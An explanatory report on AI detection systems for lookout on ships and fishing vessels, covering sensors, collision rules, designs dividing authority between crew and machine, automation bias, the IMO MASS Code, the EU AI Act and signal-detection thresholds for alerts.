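# Human decision or autonomous action on AI detections at sea: evidence from ships and fishing vessels

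## Keeping a lookout at sea, and what the machine adds

Ships and fishing vessels increasingly carry cameras, radars and heat sensors whose output a computer program analyzes as it arrives. A detection is the program's report that something is there, such as a boat ahead, a person in the water, a whale, or a fish on the sorting belt. Usually nothing happens until a crew member acts on the detection, though some systems can change a ship's course by themselves. There is a fair amount of evidence on whether the crew member's involvement improves the result, scattered across laboratories, ship simulators, accident files and fishing ports.

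Before AI detection systems were introduced, people kept the lookout themselves. The watchkeeper is the person in charge of navigation and lookout at a given time. On a merchant ship, this is normally a deck officer on a watch of several hours, with a second crew member as dedicated lookout after dark. On a small fishing boat, it is often the skipper, working alone. The watchkeeper follows the vessel's position on the chart, monitors the autopilot, listens to the radio and keeps track of everything nearby that the vessel could hit.

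Rule 5 of the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times, with no allowance for a small crew. The lookout must be kept "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means" that suit the conditions, and must be good enough to judge the whole situation and the risk of collision (US Coast Guard, *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*). *Rule 5* (2016), a leaflet from the ship insurer North of England P&I Association, describes the duty more bluntly: "Looking means looking out of the windows, all the time."

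Britain's chief accident inspector wrote in the Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) that "humans do not make good monitors" and that a watchkeeper with too little to do will find something else to do. The inspector added that watchkeepers can also be reluctant to switch on the functions that would warn them.

However, a good lookout does more than spot things. Douglas Owen, a human factors consultant interviewed by Laursen (2026) in *Tech Talk*, pointed out that a bridge team shares an understanding of the passage plan, the weather and the traffic. When something absorbs the officer's attention, the lookout may step in to cover, which no detector does.

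### How often it goes wrong

The European Maritime Safety Agency's *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2025* (2025) counts 2,659 casualties and incidents in 2024, involving 2,864 ships, 457 of them fishing vessels. In these events, 37 people died. Over the ten years to 2024, collisions caused 33.8% of the deaths in accidents to ships, and flooding and foundering caused 23.5%. These percentages exclude deaths in accidents to a person on board, such as a fall.

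Figures for 2025 from elsewhere look similar. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (2026) recorded 257 marine accidents and six deaths. Accidents were up from 213 the year before but 4% below the ten-year average. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority lists poor lookout among the common contributing factors in 2025 incidents. It found operational shortfalls in over half of incidents on domestic commercial vessels, most often in vessel control and navigation, which includes keeping an effective lookout.

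European investigators found a human element in 78.8% of the casualties they examined between 2015 and 2024. This is weak evidence for automation, because people are usually involved in accidents on crewed ships and the figure doesn't show how a machine would have done in their place. Nobody counts the collisions that watchkeepers prevented. Investigators also choose their cases, and they investigated 83.9% of very serious casualties but 0.7% of less serious ones.

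### What each sensor picks up

Radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes. It gives distance and bearing in darkness and fog, and it picks up a large steel ship from far away. A low hull of wood or fibreglass returns a weak echo, which can disappear among the echoes from waves and rain, known as clutter. If the watchkeeper turns up the filter that suppresses clutter, it may remove the boat's echo too. Under Rule 6 of the COLREGs, ships with radar must choose a safe speed that allows for the possibility that radar will not pick up small vessels or floating objects in time. Rule 7 forbids assumptions based on "scanty radar information".

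Vessels that carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS) broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio, and nearby receivers plot the result. AIS works round headlands and in any visibility, and it supplies a name to call on the radio. But it shows only vessels that have a working set switched on, not driftwood, swimmers or whales, and it repeats any errors from the sender's equipment.

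Daylight cameras show shape and colour, which radar does not, so a program or a person can tell a yacht from a buoy. They fail in glare, darkness or fog, or when there is salt on the lens. Tervo and Lehtovaara's *Electronic lookout for increased ship safety* compares a zoom camera mounted ten metres up with a human lookout who just meets the international eyesight standard. For a boat 4.7 metres long and one metre high, it puts the camera's range at 3.8 kilometres. The person's range is 1.7 kilometres when looking almost straight at the boat and 100 metres when looking 30 degrees to one side. For the largest tankers, the camera's range is only slightly longer than the person's, at 36.9 kilometres against 34.2.

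Both men work for ABB, which develops electronic lookouts, and their comparison needs some care. The human ranges are estimates. The 1.7-kilometre figure is the distance at which an object one metre high fills two arcminutes (one thirtieth of a degree), the resolution they assume for the eye. The camera trial used two pleasure craft, a stationary vessel and clear weather. At full zoom the camera covered 2.3 degrees of horizon, so scanning the full circle would take more than 150 views. The eye has the same problem, as the 100-metre figure shows, but the camera's longer range depends partly on already knowing where to point it. Tervo himself doubts the value of such comparisons. He told Laursen that people and automation differ so much that the demand for "equivalent or better" performance loses its meaning for any single function.

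Thermal cameras detect heat emitted as long-wave infrared, so they work in the dark. A warm engine or a whale's breath can stand out against cold sea, but a hull at the same temperature as the water may hardly show. Heavy rain and thick fog absorb the signal. Water also blocks these wavelengths, so little more than a swimmer's head is visible. Short-wave infrared cameras use reflected light instead, and Tervo and Lehtovaara say they can pick out vessels through fog.

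None of these devices detects sound. Rule 5 requires watchkeepers to listen because vessels sound signals in fog, and a watchkeeper with the door open may hear a boat's engine before the boat appears on any screen.

### From a speck to a change of course

The machine adds a chain of inferences to the sensor data, starting with detection. A program, now usually a neural network trained on labelled images, marks part of an image as probably containing an object and gives it a score. The designer sets the score above which the machine reports the object.

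The next step is tracking, in which the program links detections from successive images or radar sweeps into one object with a course and speed, and tries to match it with any AIS signal from the same spot. Tracking filters out brief detections, such as a breaking wave, but adds some delay. The program then classifies the object. Duties under the COLREGs depend on the type of vessel, so a wrong classification can lead to the wrong rule being applied. For example, a ship under engine power must normally keep clear of one engaged in fishing.

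The fourth step estimates risk, and here the standard measures are the closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest distance at which the two vessels will pass if neither changes course or speed, and the time remaining until then (TCPA). Write **r** for the other vessel's position relative to one's own ship and **v** for its relative velocity. Then

TCPA = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

CPA = |**r** + **v** × TCPA|

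Suppose a ship is heading north at 12 knots. A boat lies three nautical miles to the east and four to the north, heading west at 8 knots. The boat's velocity relative to the ship is 8 knots westward and 12 southward, so TCPA is 72/208 of an hour, or about 21 minutes, and CPA is 0.28 nautical miles, roughly 500 metres. Many officers would want more room. A watchkeeper without a computer can recognise the same danger using Rule 7, under which risk of collision exists if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel does not appreciably change. Here the bearing shifts by three degrees in ten minutes while the distance almost halves.

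The program can then suggest a manoeuvre by testing possible courses and speeds against the predicted tracks. Rule 8 requires action that is taken in ample time and is large enough for the other vessel to notice, rather than a series of small alterations. Either a person at the controls or the autopilot, on command, then carries out the manoeuvre. Rule 8 also requires checking its effect until the other vessel is past and clear.

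A person can be placed at almost any step in this chain. A verifier may check detections before they reach the crew. The watchkeeper may receive a warning and work out the response unaided, receive a proposed course and approve it, or watch the machine steer and overrule it. A collision-avoidance system from the company Anschütz, which Laursen describes, has a confirmation function after the one that calculates the ship's path. Each arrangement divides authority between person and machine differently. Someone who waits for alerts can reject a false one, but can notice a boat that the program missed only by also looking out of the window.

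### Why fishing vessels are a hard case

A fishing boat is hard to detect from another ship for most of the reasons just described. It is small and low, often made of fibreglass or wood, and may carry no AIS. The international requirement to carry AIS is aimed at larger merchant ships and passenger ships, and the European Union's rule for fishing vessels applies only to those longer than 15 metres.

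A fishing vessel's movements are the other difficulty. The COLREGs define a vessel engaged in fishing as one whose gear restricts its ability to manoeuvre, so it may be unable to get out of the way. It also stops, turns and speeds up for reasons invisible from outside. If the boat in the example above tows gear at 3 knots instead of travelling at 8, the formula correctly gives a comfortable CPA of 1.9 nautical miles, assuming neither vessel changes speed. If the crew lift the gear immediately afterwards and head off at 8 knots, that assumption fails and the CPA falls back to about 0.3 nautical miles.

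On a fishing vessel, the person on lookout may also be running a winch or sorting fish, or may have gone without sleep. After a tanker and a trawler collided off Scotland in 2024, the Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Safety flyer to the fishing industry* noted that watchkeepers on smaller fishing vessels too often have little or no formal training in navigation or the collision rules. Another of the Branch's flyers concerns an exhausted skipper who fell asleep. A working watch alarm, which sounds unless the watchkeeper shows signs of being awake, typically by pressing a button, would have had a good chance of waking the skipper. An AI detection system has the most to offer on boats like these, but there may be nobody free to check what it reports.

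Accident rates may understate the problem on fishing vessels. The European agency's figures show an average of 63 occurrences per thousand fishing vessels a year between 2015 and 2024, against 131 for the fleet as a whole, but the fishing rate covers only vessels over 15 metres, which leaves out the boats with the smallest crews. However, of the 22 people who died in accidents involving EU-registered ships in 2025, eight were on fishing vessels, as many as on cargo ships, according to the Eurostat data in The Brussels Times' *EU-registered ships saw 22 fatalities in 2025, deaths rise globally* (2026). Eurostat counts deaths on a different basis from the maritime agency, so the two sets of figures do not form a series.

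### What the machine looks for, and how it can be wrong

Four detection tasks recur in the evidence. Spotting other vessels is safety-critical, and in open water it usually leaves minutes to decide what to do. Spotting people is also safety-critical but leaves far less time. A person overboard in cold water can swim for minutes at best, and a person caught in deck machinery has seconds. British investigators opened cases on two fatal losses overboard from UK fishing vessels in 2024.

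Detecting whales is partly a matter of safety and partly one of conservation. A strike can kill the whale and damage a small vessel, but a large ship's crew may not notice it. In electronic monitoring, cameras on fishing vessels record the catch that comes aboard and what goes back over the side, so that authorities can check compliance with quotas and discard rules. A reviewer ashore may look at the footage weeks later. An error can produce a false record or an unfair accusation, but taking time over the review does not put lives at risk.

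The same four outcomes apply to every task.

| | Something relevant is there | Nothing relevant is there |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine alerts** | Hit | False alarm (false positive) |
| **The machine stays silent** | Miss (false negative) | Correct silence |

What counts as "relevant" in this table depends on the system's task. A gull that the program mistakes for a swimmer is clearly a false alarm. A real boat that will pass two miles clear is a hit for a system meant to find boats, but a false alarm for one meant to warn of collisions. Correct silence is even harder to count, because time on an empty sea doesn't divide naturally into separate events. Developers therefore often report false alarms per hour or per day, but such a rate means little without the number of real boats, swimmers or whales that came by in the same time.

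## Who makes the final decision: the designs and the rules

Suppose a cargo ship is making 12 knots on a dark night and a small fishing boat is stopped ahead, without lights or AIS. A thermal camera detects the boat's warm engine from two nautical miles away, ten minutes before the ship would hit it. Large ships turn slowly, so assume the turn must begin at least one nautical mile off, which leaves five minutes to decide. The designs below all start with this detection, but they differ in who may act on it and in what the ship does if the person on watch does nothing.

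### One boat, four arrangements

In the simplest design, the system only alerts the officer. A buzzer sounds and a box appears around the detected boat on a screen. The officer checks the radar, looks out of the window and decides whether to turn, and which way. If the officer does nothing, the ship holds its course, even if that leads to a collision. Some alarms call the master or another officer when nobody acknowledges them, but the ship still holds its course until someone acts.

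Other systems propose a manoeuvre and wait for consent. The screen shows a new course 25 degrees to starboard and the distance at which the ship would pass the boat, and the officer presses a button to accept. If the officer does nothing, the ship holds its course, so this too is decision support. But the officer now judges a proposed manoeuvre instead of working one out, and can accept it in a second. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reviews research on automation bias, which is accepting a machine's output without enough checking. This bias tends to increase when the machine recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the user's own analysis. In a 1992 flight-simulator study that the paper cites, an automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the healthy engine during an engine fire. Of the pilots using it, 75% shut down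 the healthy engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

Supervised autonomy reverses the default. The screen shows that the ship will turn in, say, 60 seconds unless someone cancels. If the officer has fallen asleep, the ship still turns and avoids the boat. But if the program has mistaken a flock of gulls for a boat and nobody cancels, the ship turns unnecessarily, possibly towards another vessel that the program has missed.

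The length of the countdown should depend on how much time the ship has before it must turn. If it has five minutes, the designer can give the officer two or three of them to look. If the camera detects the boat only half a mile away, the ship should already have begun to turn. Any countdown would delay the turn further, so the program should skip it, and supervised autonomy becomes full autonomy for that encounter.

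Under full autonomy, the machine turns the ship with nobody watching or able to step in at that moment. Nobody will correct a poor choice, so the important question is what the program does when it can't classify an object or loses a sensor, rather than what happens if a person does nothing.

None of the four designs helps with a boat that the program misses, which still takes someone looking out of the window.

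The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, classified ships differently in its early work on autonomous ships. *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code* (Cain and Orford, 2022) lists the IMO's four degrees of autonomy. Degree one is a crewed ship with some automated processes and decision support. Degree two is a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board, degree three is a remotely controlled ship without them, and degree four is a fully autonomous ship. The degrees depend mostly on where the crew are, so a system that turns the ship unless the officer cancels the turn could fall into degree one, alongside a camera that only sounds a buzzer.

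### A verifier between the machine and the crew

A person ashore can also check detections before the crew see them, as some whale-alert services do. In the example, the ship sends the thermal image by satellite, and a verifier decides within about a minute whether it shows a boat. The officer hears fewer false alarms, but the check takes time, depends on the data link, and adds a second person who can be wrong.

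The default for unreviewed alerts also matters. If the system holds every alert until the verifier approves it, and the verifier is busy or has lost the connection, a correct detection never reaches the officer, who doesn't know there is a decision to make. If unreviewed alerts go through automatically after 30 seconds, the same lapse delays the alert by half a minute and may let through a false alarm. Holding detections for approval is easier to defend for catch records, which can wait, than for a boat ten minutes ahead.

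### What makes the decision real

An officer with a cancel button has formal authority over the ship, but can exercise it only if the design allows, among other things, enough time. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) collects estimates of how long people take to regain control. Experiments with highly automated inland vessels suggest it takes more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios, while surveys about merchant ships suggest it takes minutes, including the walk to the controls. A 60-second countdown may therefore be more than enough for an officer already at the window but too short for one in the chartroom.

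The person also needs evidence that doesn't come from the machine's own conclusion. By Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, an error counts as automation bias only if contradicting evidence was available to the person who made it. They call the bias weak when the person didn't look at the evidence, which they regard as a form of negligence, and strong when the person looked and deferred to the machine anyway. An officer who can see the radar picture, the unprocessed thermal image and the sea can check the detection against them, but a remote operator who receives only an icon labelled "vessel" has nothing to check it against, so that operator's consent can't catch the program's errors.

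A display should also show which areas the system has not covered. The screen can be empty because the sea is empty, but also because there is salt on the lens, the camera is pointing elsewhere, or a hull is too small to detect at that range. Operators who tested Christensen and colleagues' system asked to see when it had last detected an object and whether it was still tracking it, which they thought would have saved them needless scanning. Tests of whether such displays improve decisions are covered with the simulator studies.

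Confidence scores can mislead officers. Jovchevski and colleagues note that bias tends to rise when users get no indication of confidence for each case, but a neural network's score is not automatically a probability. If the program marks a hundred objects at 0.9 and only sixty turn out to be boats, an officer who reads the score as "90% likely" is worse informed than one who sees no number. Explanations in words can also mislead. Some of the models that Christensen and colleagues tested advised slowing down or keeping clear without having recognised the hazard. The advice sounded seamanlike, which could make the mistake harder to notice.

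An override should work immediately and through equipment that doesn't depend on the system it overrides, so that it still works if that system's computer freezes. The last requirement is a safe fallback for when the system reaches its limits and no person has taken over. Stopping is often the right fallback in a quiet harbour, but a stopped ship is an obstacle in a busy shipping lane, and a large ship needs a long distance to stop.

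Jovchevski and colleagues would also deliberately slow users down with prompts to reflect on a recommendation or consider reasons to doubt it. The delay could be worthwhile when there are five minutes to spare, but probably not when someone is in cold water.

### A worked design: alert, short manoeuvre, override

Christensen and colleagues, most of them at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, have built and tried a system that acts between an alert and the moment a remote operator takes control. It is meant for hazards whose meaning matters more than their position, such as a flag showing that divers are below. Ordinary collision-avoidance software treats the flag as a small floating object to be passed at a modest distance.

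When a fast monitor detects that the scene looks unlike normal operation, the system takes a single camera image and marks which parts are water. It draws short straight paths ahead of the vessel and discards any that pass within 40 pixels of something that isn't water. Up to 15 numbered paths remain, with option 0 reserved for holding position. A vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images and text, receives the numbered image and picks one option. The vessel follows that path at one knot until the operator takes over or the alert clears. The model can't create new paths or change the voyage plan.

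If the operator does nothing, the vessel still makes its short move, so this is supervised autonomy within narrow limits. If the model takes too long, returns an unusable answer or has no safe path to choose from, the vessel holds position and the system notifies the operator.

The operator overrides with a joystick. Write M for the machine's steering force, H for the operator's, and α for a blending factor that rises from 0 to 1 during the takeover. The force applied is

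(1 − α) × M + (0.5 + 0.5α) × H

When the operator first touches the controls, α is 0, so the machine's command counts in full and the operator's counts for half. By the end of the phase-in period, only the operator's counts. This blending smooths the handover and lets the vessel return to automatic control if the signal drops partway through. However, the "immediate" override is only partial at first. If the operator and the machine give equal and opposite commands, the machine's prevails until α passes one third. How long that takes depends on the phase-in period the designer sets.

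The team tested how well AI models chose a path in 40 harbour scenes, ten each with diver flags, people in the water, fires and warning signs. They used an AI image editor to add the fires and signs to real photographs. At least 11 people rated the options for each scene. The best model, a version of GPT-5, chose a path that the raters found acceptable in 68% of scenes, based on the majority of three attempts. Always holding position was acceptable in 45% of scenes, and always taking the path furthest to starboard in 50%. These estimates are uncertain because there were so few scenes, with ranges of 52% to 80% for the model and 35% to 65% for the starboard rule. In simulations of the ten fire scenes, the model's choices left the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire after a minute, while keeping course brought it 4.3 metres closer.

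The researchers then did five runs on the water with a small research ferry and a diver flag. The whole chain worked, and each time the operator took control and brought the ferry to the dock. However, the researchers triggered the alerts by hand, so the runs didn't test whether the monitor would detect the flag. The model took about 30 seconds to respond, long enough for a ferry at one knot to travel 15 metres and a ship at 12 knots to travel 185. There were also no comparison runs without an operator, so the results can't show how much the override adds to safety.

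### Who wants what

Ship managers and vendors mostly want the person kept in charge. The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* (2026) quotes Torsten Pedersen, who runs ship management for the container line CMA CGM's owned fleet. At his previous company, Seaspan, he expanded a watchkeeping aid from Orca AI from small trials to 100 ships. Pedersen argues that the technology helps able and motivated crews to be as good as they can be, but does nothing for a company that hires people who are content just to be on board. Orca AI's chief executive, Yarden Gross, compares it to automation in aircraft, which takes over tedious and repetitive work. "The human in the loop is always going to be there," he says. Pedersen adds that no owner wants a ship stuck in the middle of the Pacific with nobody aboard to fix it.

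This is a good case for skilled crews, but a weaker one for having them decide at the moment of detection, because the gains Pedersen describes came largely from reviewing recorded manoeuvres afterwards and giving captains feedback. A company could do the same with a ship that turned by itself. Orca AI also sells to crewed ships, which gives it a commercial reason to reassure crews.

Seafarers' organisations have put a similar view to the regulators. In March 2025 the international shipmasters' federation, the transport workers' federation and the Nautical Institute joined Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom in proposing to rewrite the human element chapter in IMO's draft rules. The paper circulated as the Council of the EU's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025).

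Some developers would let the officer leave the bridge when conditions allow. ABB, where Tervo and Lehtovaara work, calls this B0, after the E0 notation for engine rooms that run for periods with no engineer present, a practice shipping accepted decades ago. Proponents argue that people are bad at keeping watch for hours in clear weather on an empty ocean. The officer could rest instead while the sensors keep scanning, and the system would call the officer back well before conditions exceed its limits. The officer would then be rested for harder stretches, such as a crowded strait the next morning. Christensen and colleagues have a related aim ashore, where they hope one operator will eventually supervise several vessels, though they acknowledge that nobody has yet published a convincing demonstration of this in realistic conditions.

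The weak point of an unattended bridge is that it relies on the lookout system to call the officer back. An engine-room alarm compares a temperature or pressure with a fixed limit, but a lookout system has to recognise an open-ended range of objects. If it fails to recognise an unlit boat, it doesn't call the officer from the cabin, and nobody is on the bridge to see the boat.

A third group thinks the usual compromise, in which a machine acts and a person oversees it, can be the worst arrangement. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an overseer a "moral crumple zone" because the person takes the blame and protects the company and its technology, as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. On this view, an officer who has 20 seconds, one processed image and a cancel button will prevent few collisions but can be blamed for those that happen. The officer's presence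 may also help a company win approval for a system that regulators would otherwise reject. In a compatible argument about military targeting software, Jovchevski and colleagues say that errors count as wrongful use of the system, rather than automation bias, if operators had no reasonable chance to verify the output.

The crumple-zone argument can support giving the officer real control, or removing the officer and holding the company responsible. It is also a reason not to treat the mere presence of a person as a safeguard.

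### The MASS Code

The main international rules are in IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. IMO (2026) announced the adoption on 21 May 2026, and the Code took effect on 1 July. It is voluntary, so almost every provision uses "should". It covers cargo ships under SOLAS, the main international convention on ship safety, and the remote operations centres where people ashore monitor or steer them. It excludes warships and high-speed cargo craft.

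Even for cargo ships, the Code applies only where the flag state, the country that registers the ship, considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient for an automated function. The law firm DAC Beachcroft nevertheless calls this a "relatively low bar", and the definitions support that view. A process is autonomous if its design lets it, under specified conditions, "determine control action(s) without human intervention". Control actions include acquiring and analysing information as well as deciding and acting. Read literally, that could describe a camera that finds boats and only sounds a buzzer. According to the preamble, however, enhanced automation alone does not bring a ship under the Code, so flag states will have to decide how much more is required.

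The Code requires the owner to set out which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, whether a person or software performs each one, who supervises it and from where. These arrangements can change during a voyage. For example, a ship might turn by itself in the open ocean but need the officer's consent near the coast. The Code doesn't use IMO's four degrees of autonomy. The classification society DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) notes that the Code applies to individual functions even when a crew is on board to perform the others.

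Every ship under the Code has a human master, who is responsible for its safe operation at all times and has the means to intervene. The master may be ashore, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment. The people managing the ship, whether on board or ashore, should be able to understand what the system reports, supervise it, verify its decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to do so, but the Code sets no minimum time.

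The navigation chapter is the relevant one for the unlit boat. The system may alter course on its own to avoid a collision, provided that it acts in good time, follows the COLREGs and doesn't create another intolerable risk. The master has to approve any change to the voyage plan. The system should keep to the planned route within predefined limits, and alert the master if circumstances call for a deviation. It seems, then, that the system could make a modest turn around the boat without anyone's consent, but would need the master's approval for a long detour around a whole fishing fleet.

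The override should be simple, independent of the system it overrides, and able to give control immediately. In the draft that Christensen and colleagues worked from in 2024, navigation systems should be "capable of being overridden at all times". In the adopted text, override should instead be possible from the locations where someone can control navigation. The difference may be small in practice, since the requirement for immediate control remains. But the text no longer requires an override to be available at every moment, for example while a shore centre has lost its link.

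If the ship leaves the conditions its designers planned for, it should enter a predefined fallback state, notify the crew and remote operators, and avoid harm to people and other ships until normal operation resumes. The ship should issue few alerts, with one per situation where practicable, and each should give the operator enough information to decide what to do. Ships should also keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. After a collision, investigators could then check whether an officer who failed to act had a realistic chance to do so.

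IMO (2026) expects a mandatory Code to be adopted by July 2030 and to enter into force on 1 January 2032. Before then, the Maritime Safety Committee is to re-establish a working group at its December 2026 session to draw up a framework for gathering experience with the voluntary Code. Work on the mandatory version is to follow in 2028. These dates may slip, as earlier ones have. In 2022, Cain and Orford reported a plan for a voluntary code in late 2024 and a mandatory one in force by 2028. DNV says the committee has already recognised that the 2032 date may need to be reconsidered. It also notes that IMO can adopt the mandatory code before the experience-gathering phase is complete.

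### Autonomous, but with someone always ready

The Code defines autonomous functions as needing no human intervention, but then requires people to oversee them. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, calls this an apparent contradiction and doubts that any function could be completely autonomous in practice under such rules. She was writing from a late draft, but the adopted text keeps both the definition and the oversight requirement. According to that text, operating a ship without any human interaction "has limitations", so the responsible people should "always be able and prepared to take over".

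On one reading there is no contradiction, because under supervised autonomy a function can work without human input while a person remains able to stop it. That reading fits both the definition and the way the industry now talks about autonomy. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president at the classification society ABS, describes autonomy as a continuum that still relies on people on board or ashore. DNV writes in *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea* that autonomy changes how people exercise responsibility without removing it.

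The practical conflict is harder to resolve. Under the Code, people should be ready to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task". An officer asleep in a cabin can't do that when the unlit boat appears, so either the officer stays awake, which removes the main benefit of the unattended bridge, or someone ashore keeps the watch. The provision also assumes that a person can stay ready for hours while the machine does the work, which is a factual question that no rule can settle.

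Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, thinks a master who can't carry out their responsibility is a likelier problem than the "responsibility gap" people usually worry about. The Code names a responsible master clearly enough, though it leaves civil and criminal liability to other law. But that master may lack the information, time, authority or equipment the responsibility requires. The duty to rescue is one example. If the ship hits the fishing boat, the master must try to save its crew, even from ashore. The Code therefore calls for rescue equipment that works without a crew on board, and a master whose ship has none can't fulfil the duty.

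Neves da Luz recommends that IMO use the coming trial period to test overrides under time pressure, failing data links and alerts from several ships at once, and argues that near misses and failed interventions would be more informative than a count of voyages without accidents. That seems right, since a voyage without accidents doesn't show whether anyone could have intervened.

### Fishing vessels and the EU's AI Act

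The MASS Code doesn't cover fishing vessels, because the part of SOLAS that defines its scope excludes them. IMO's resolution invites governments to apply the Code, as far as practicable, to autonomous ships below 500 gross tonnage, but this doesn't extend it to fishing vessels. A skipper who connects a detection camera to the autopilot of a 12-metre fishing boat therefore has no international code to follow on overrides or fallback states, only national rules where they exist.

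The COLREGs do apply to fishing vessels. The skipper must still keep a proper lookout under Rule 5, and Rule 2 holds owners, masters and crews responsible for neglecting ordinary precautions. Fishing crews will also meet ships that operate under the Code. These ships have no privileges over conventional vessels, so a container ship steering itself must give a boat with its nets out the same room as any other ship must.

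The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act does not apply directly to marine equipment. Article 2 exempts AI in products covered by certain older laws, including the Marine Equipment Directive, from most of the Act's requirements. The exemption covers Article 14, which requires that people can understand, monitor and override high-risk AI systems and mentions automation bias. However, Article 105 obliges the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements, including human oversight, into account when it sets technical standards under the directive. Any effect on a ship's bridge would come through those standards.

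The directive covers equipment that international conventions require ships to carry and flag states to approve. A lookout camera that an owner adds voluntarily may fall outside both the directive and the Act's high-risk category. Recreational craft are on a different list, and the Act's requirements can apply directly to their safety components if those components need outside assessment. The law could therefore require human oversight of a collision-avoidance system on a yacht but not of the same system on a trawler.

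## What false alarms and misses cost

The score at which a detection program sounds its buzzer is a compromise between missing boats and sounding false alarms. On a thermal camera, boats tend to score high and gulls low, but a small boat with a cold engine can score lower than a dense flock of gulls. As long as the scores overlap, every setting will miss some boats or sound the buzzer for some gulls, and most will do both.

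The standard tool for analysing this problem is signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s. It separates how well a detector can tell two states of the world apart from how readily it alerts. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, call the first sensitivity and the second the criterion, or threshold. Poor light, a small target or weak eyesight limits sensitivity. The criterion turns ambiguous evidence into a definite answer, and the observer can move it at will.

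If a detector's scores for real hazards and its scores for everything else form two bell curves of equal width, its sensitivity is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations, written d′ ("d-prime"). At a d′ of 0 the curves coincide and the detector does no better than guessing. If hazards and non-hazards are equally common and the threshold lies halfway between the peaks, the detector gets 69% of cases right at a d′ of 1, 84% at 2 and 93% at 3.

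An analyst can work out d′ from test results without seeing the curves:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

Lowering the threshold catches more boats but also causes more false alarms from gulls. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) point out in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that an observer can't reduce misses this way without increasing false alarms. Reducing both requires a higher d′, which might come from a better lens or from following an object over several images before scoring it. A buyer can learn very little from a hit rate alone, because a device that buzzed continuously would have a hit rate of 100%.

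### Where to set the threshold

The best threshold depends on how common hazards are and on what each error costs. The theory expresses it as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier a given score is if the object is a real hazard than if it isn't. The program should alert when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

where p is the share of tracked objects that are real hazards.

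The rule comes from comparing two expected costs. The expected cost of staying silent is the probability that the object is a hazard times the cost of a miss. The expected cost of alerting is the probability that the object is harmless times the cost of a false alarm. The program should alert when silence has the higher expected cost, and rearranging that inequality gives the rule. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, measure each cost against the correct decision in the same situation, so the cost of a miss is what the ship loses compared with a hit.

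Suppose that one tracked object in 200 is a real hazard, so p is 0.005 and the first fraction is 199. By itself, that rarity would mean the program needs strong evidence before an alert is worthwhile. But if a miss does 200 times as much harm as a false alarm, the second fraction is 1/200 and the product is about 1, so the program should alert whenever the score fits a hazard even slightly better than it fits anything else.

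The value of p changes during a voyage. Among the boats outside a fishing harbour it might be 0.05, which lowers the required ratio to about 0.1 if the costs stay the same. A threshold set at the factory will therefore be wrong for part of the voyage.

The consequences are harder to measure, partly because they fall on different people. A false alarm takes some of the officer's attention, while a miss may kill a fishing crew. A whale strike may barely affect a large ship. A manufacturer can expect blame for a miss but may never hear about the false alarms, so it has a reason to set the threshold low. Maniscalco and colleagues warn against calling a criterion optimal without saying what it is optimal for.

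Low thresholds are the norm in safety-related work. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) calls this the fail-safe approach. Systems sound an alarm at the slightest deviation from normal, and most of the alarms are false. Software that looks for naval mines in sonar images also typically has a low threshold, because missing a mine has such serious consequences, according to *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021).

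### An invented week of alerts

In an invented example, a fishing boat's detection system tracks 1,000 objects in a week, five of them real hazards. The skipper can choose between two settings.

| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 95% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 0.2% |
| True alerts per week | 4.75 | 4.0 |
| False alerts per week | 19.9 | 2.0 |
| Hazards missed per week | 0.25 | 1.0 |
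| Share of alerts that are true | 19% | 67% |

Both settings have a d′ of about 3.7, so they are the same detector with two thresholds. The detector is very good, yet on the lenient setting four alerts out of five are false because real hazards are such a small share of everything the system tracks. This share is called the base rate. The lenient setting flags 2% of the 995 harmless objects, which is about 20 false alerts, and 95% of the five hazards, which is about five correct ones.

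The last row of the table gives the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true. It depends on how common hazards are as well as on the detector, so a value measured in one place may not hold in another. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, where half of the items were faulty, 90% of the better alarm system's alerts were true. With the same hit and false-alarm rates but only five hazards per thousand objects, about 4% would be true. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, describe the same problem on the road, where collisions are so rare that even a sensitive alarm with few errors will give mostly false alerts.

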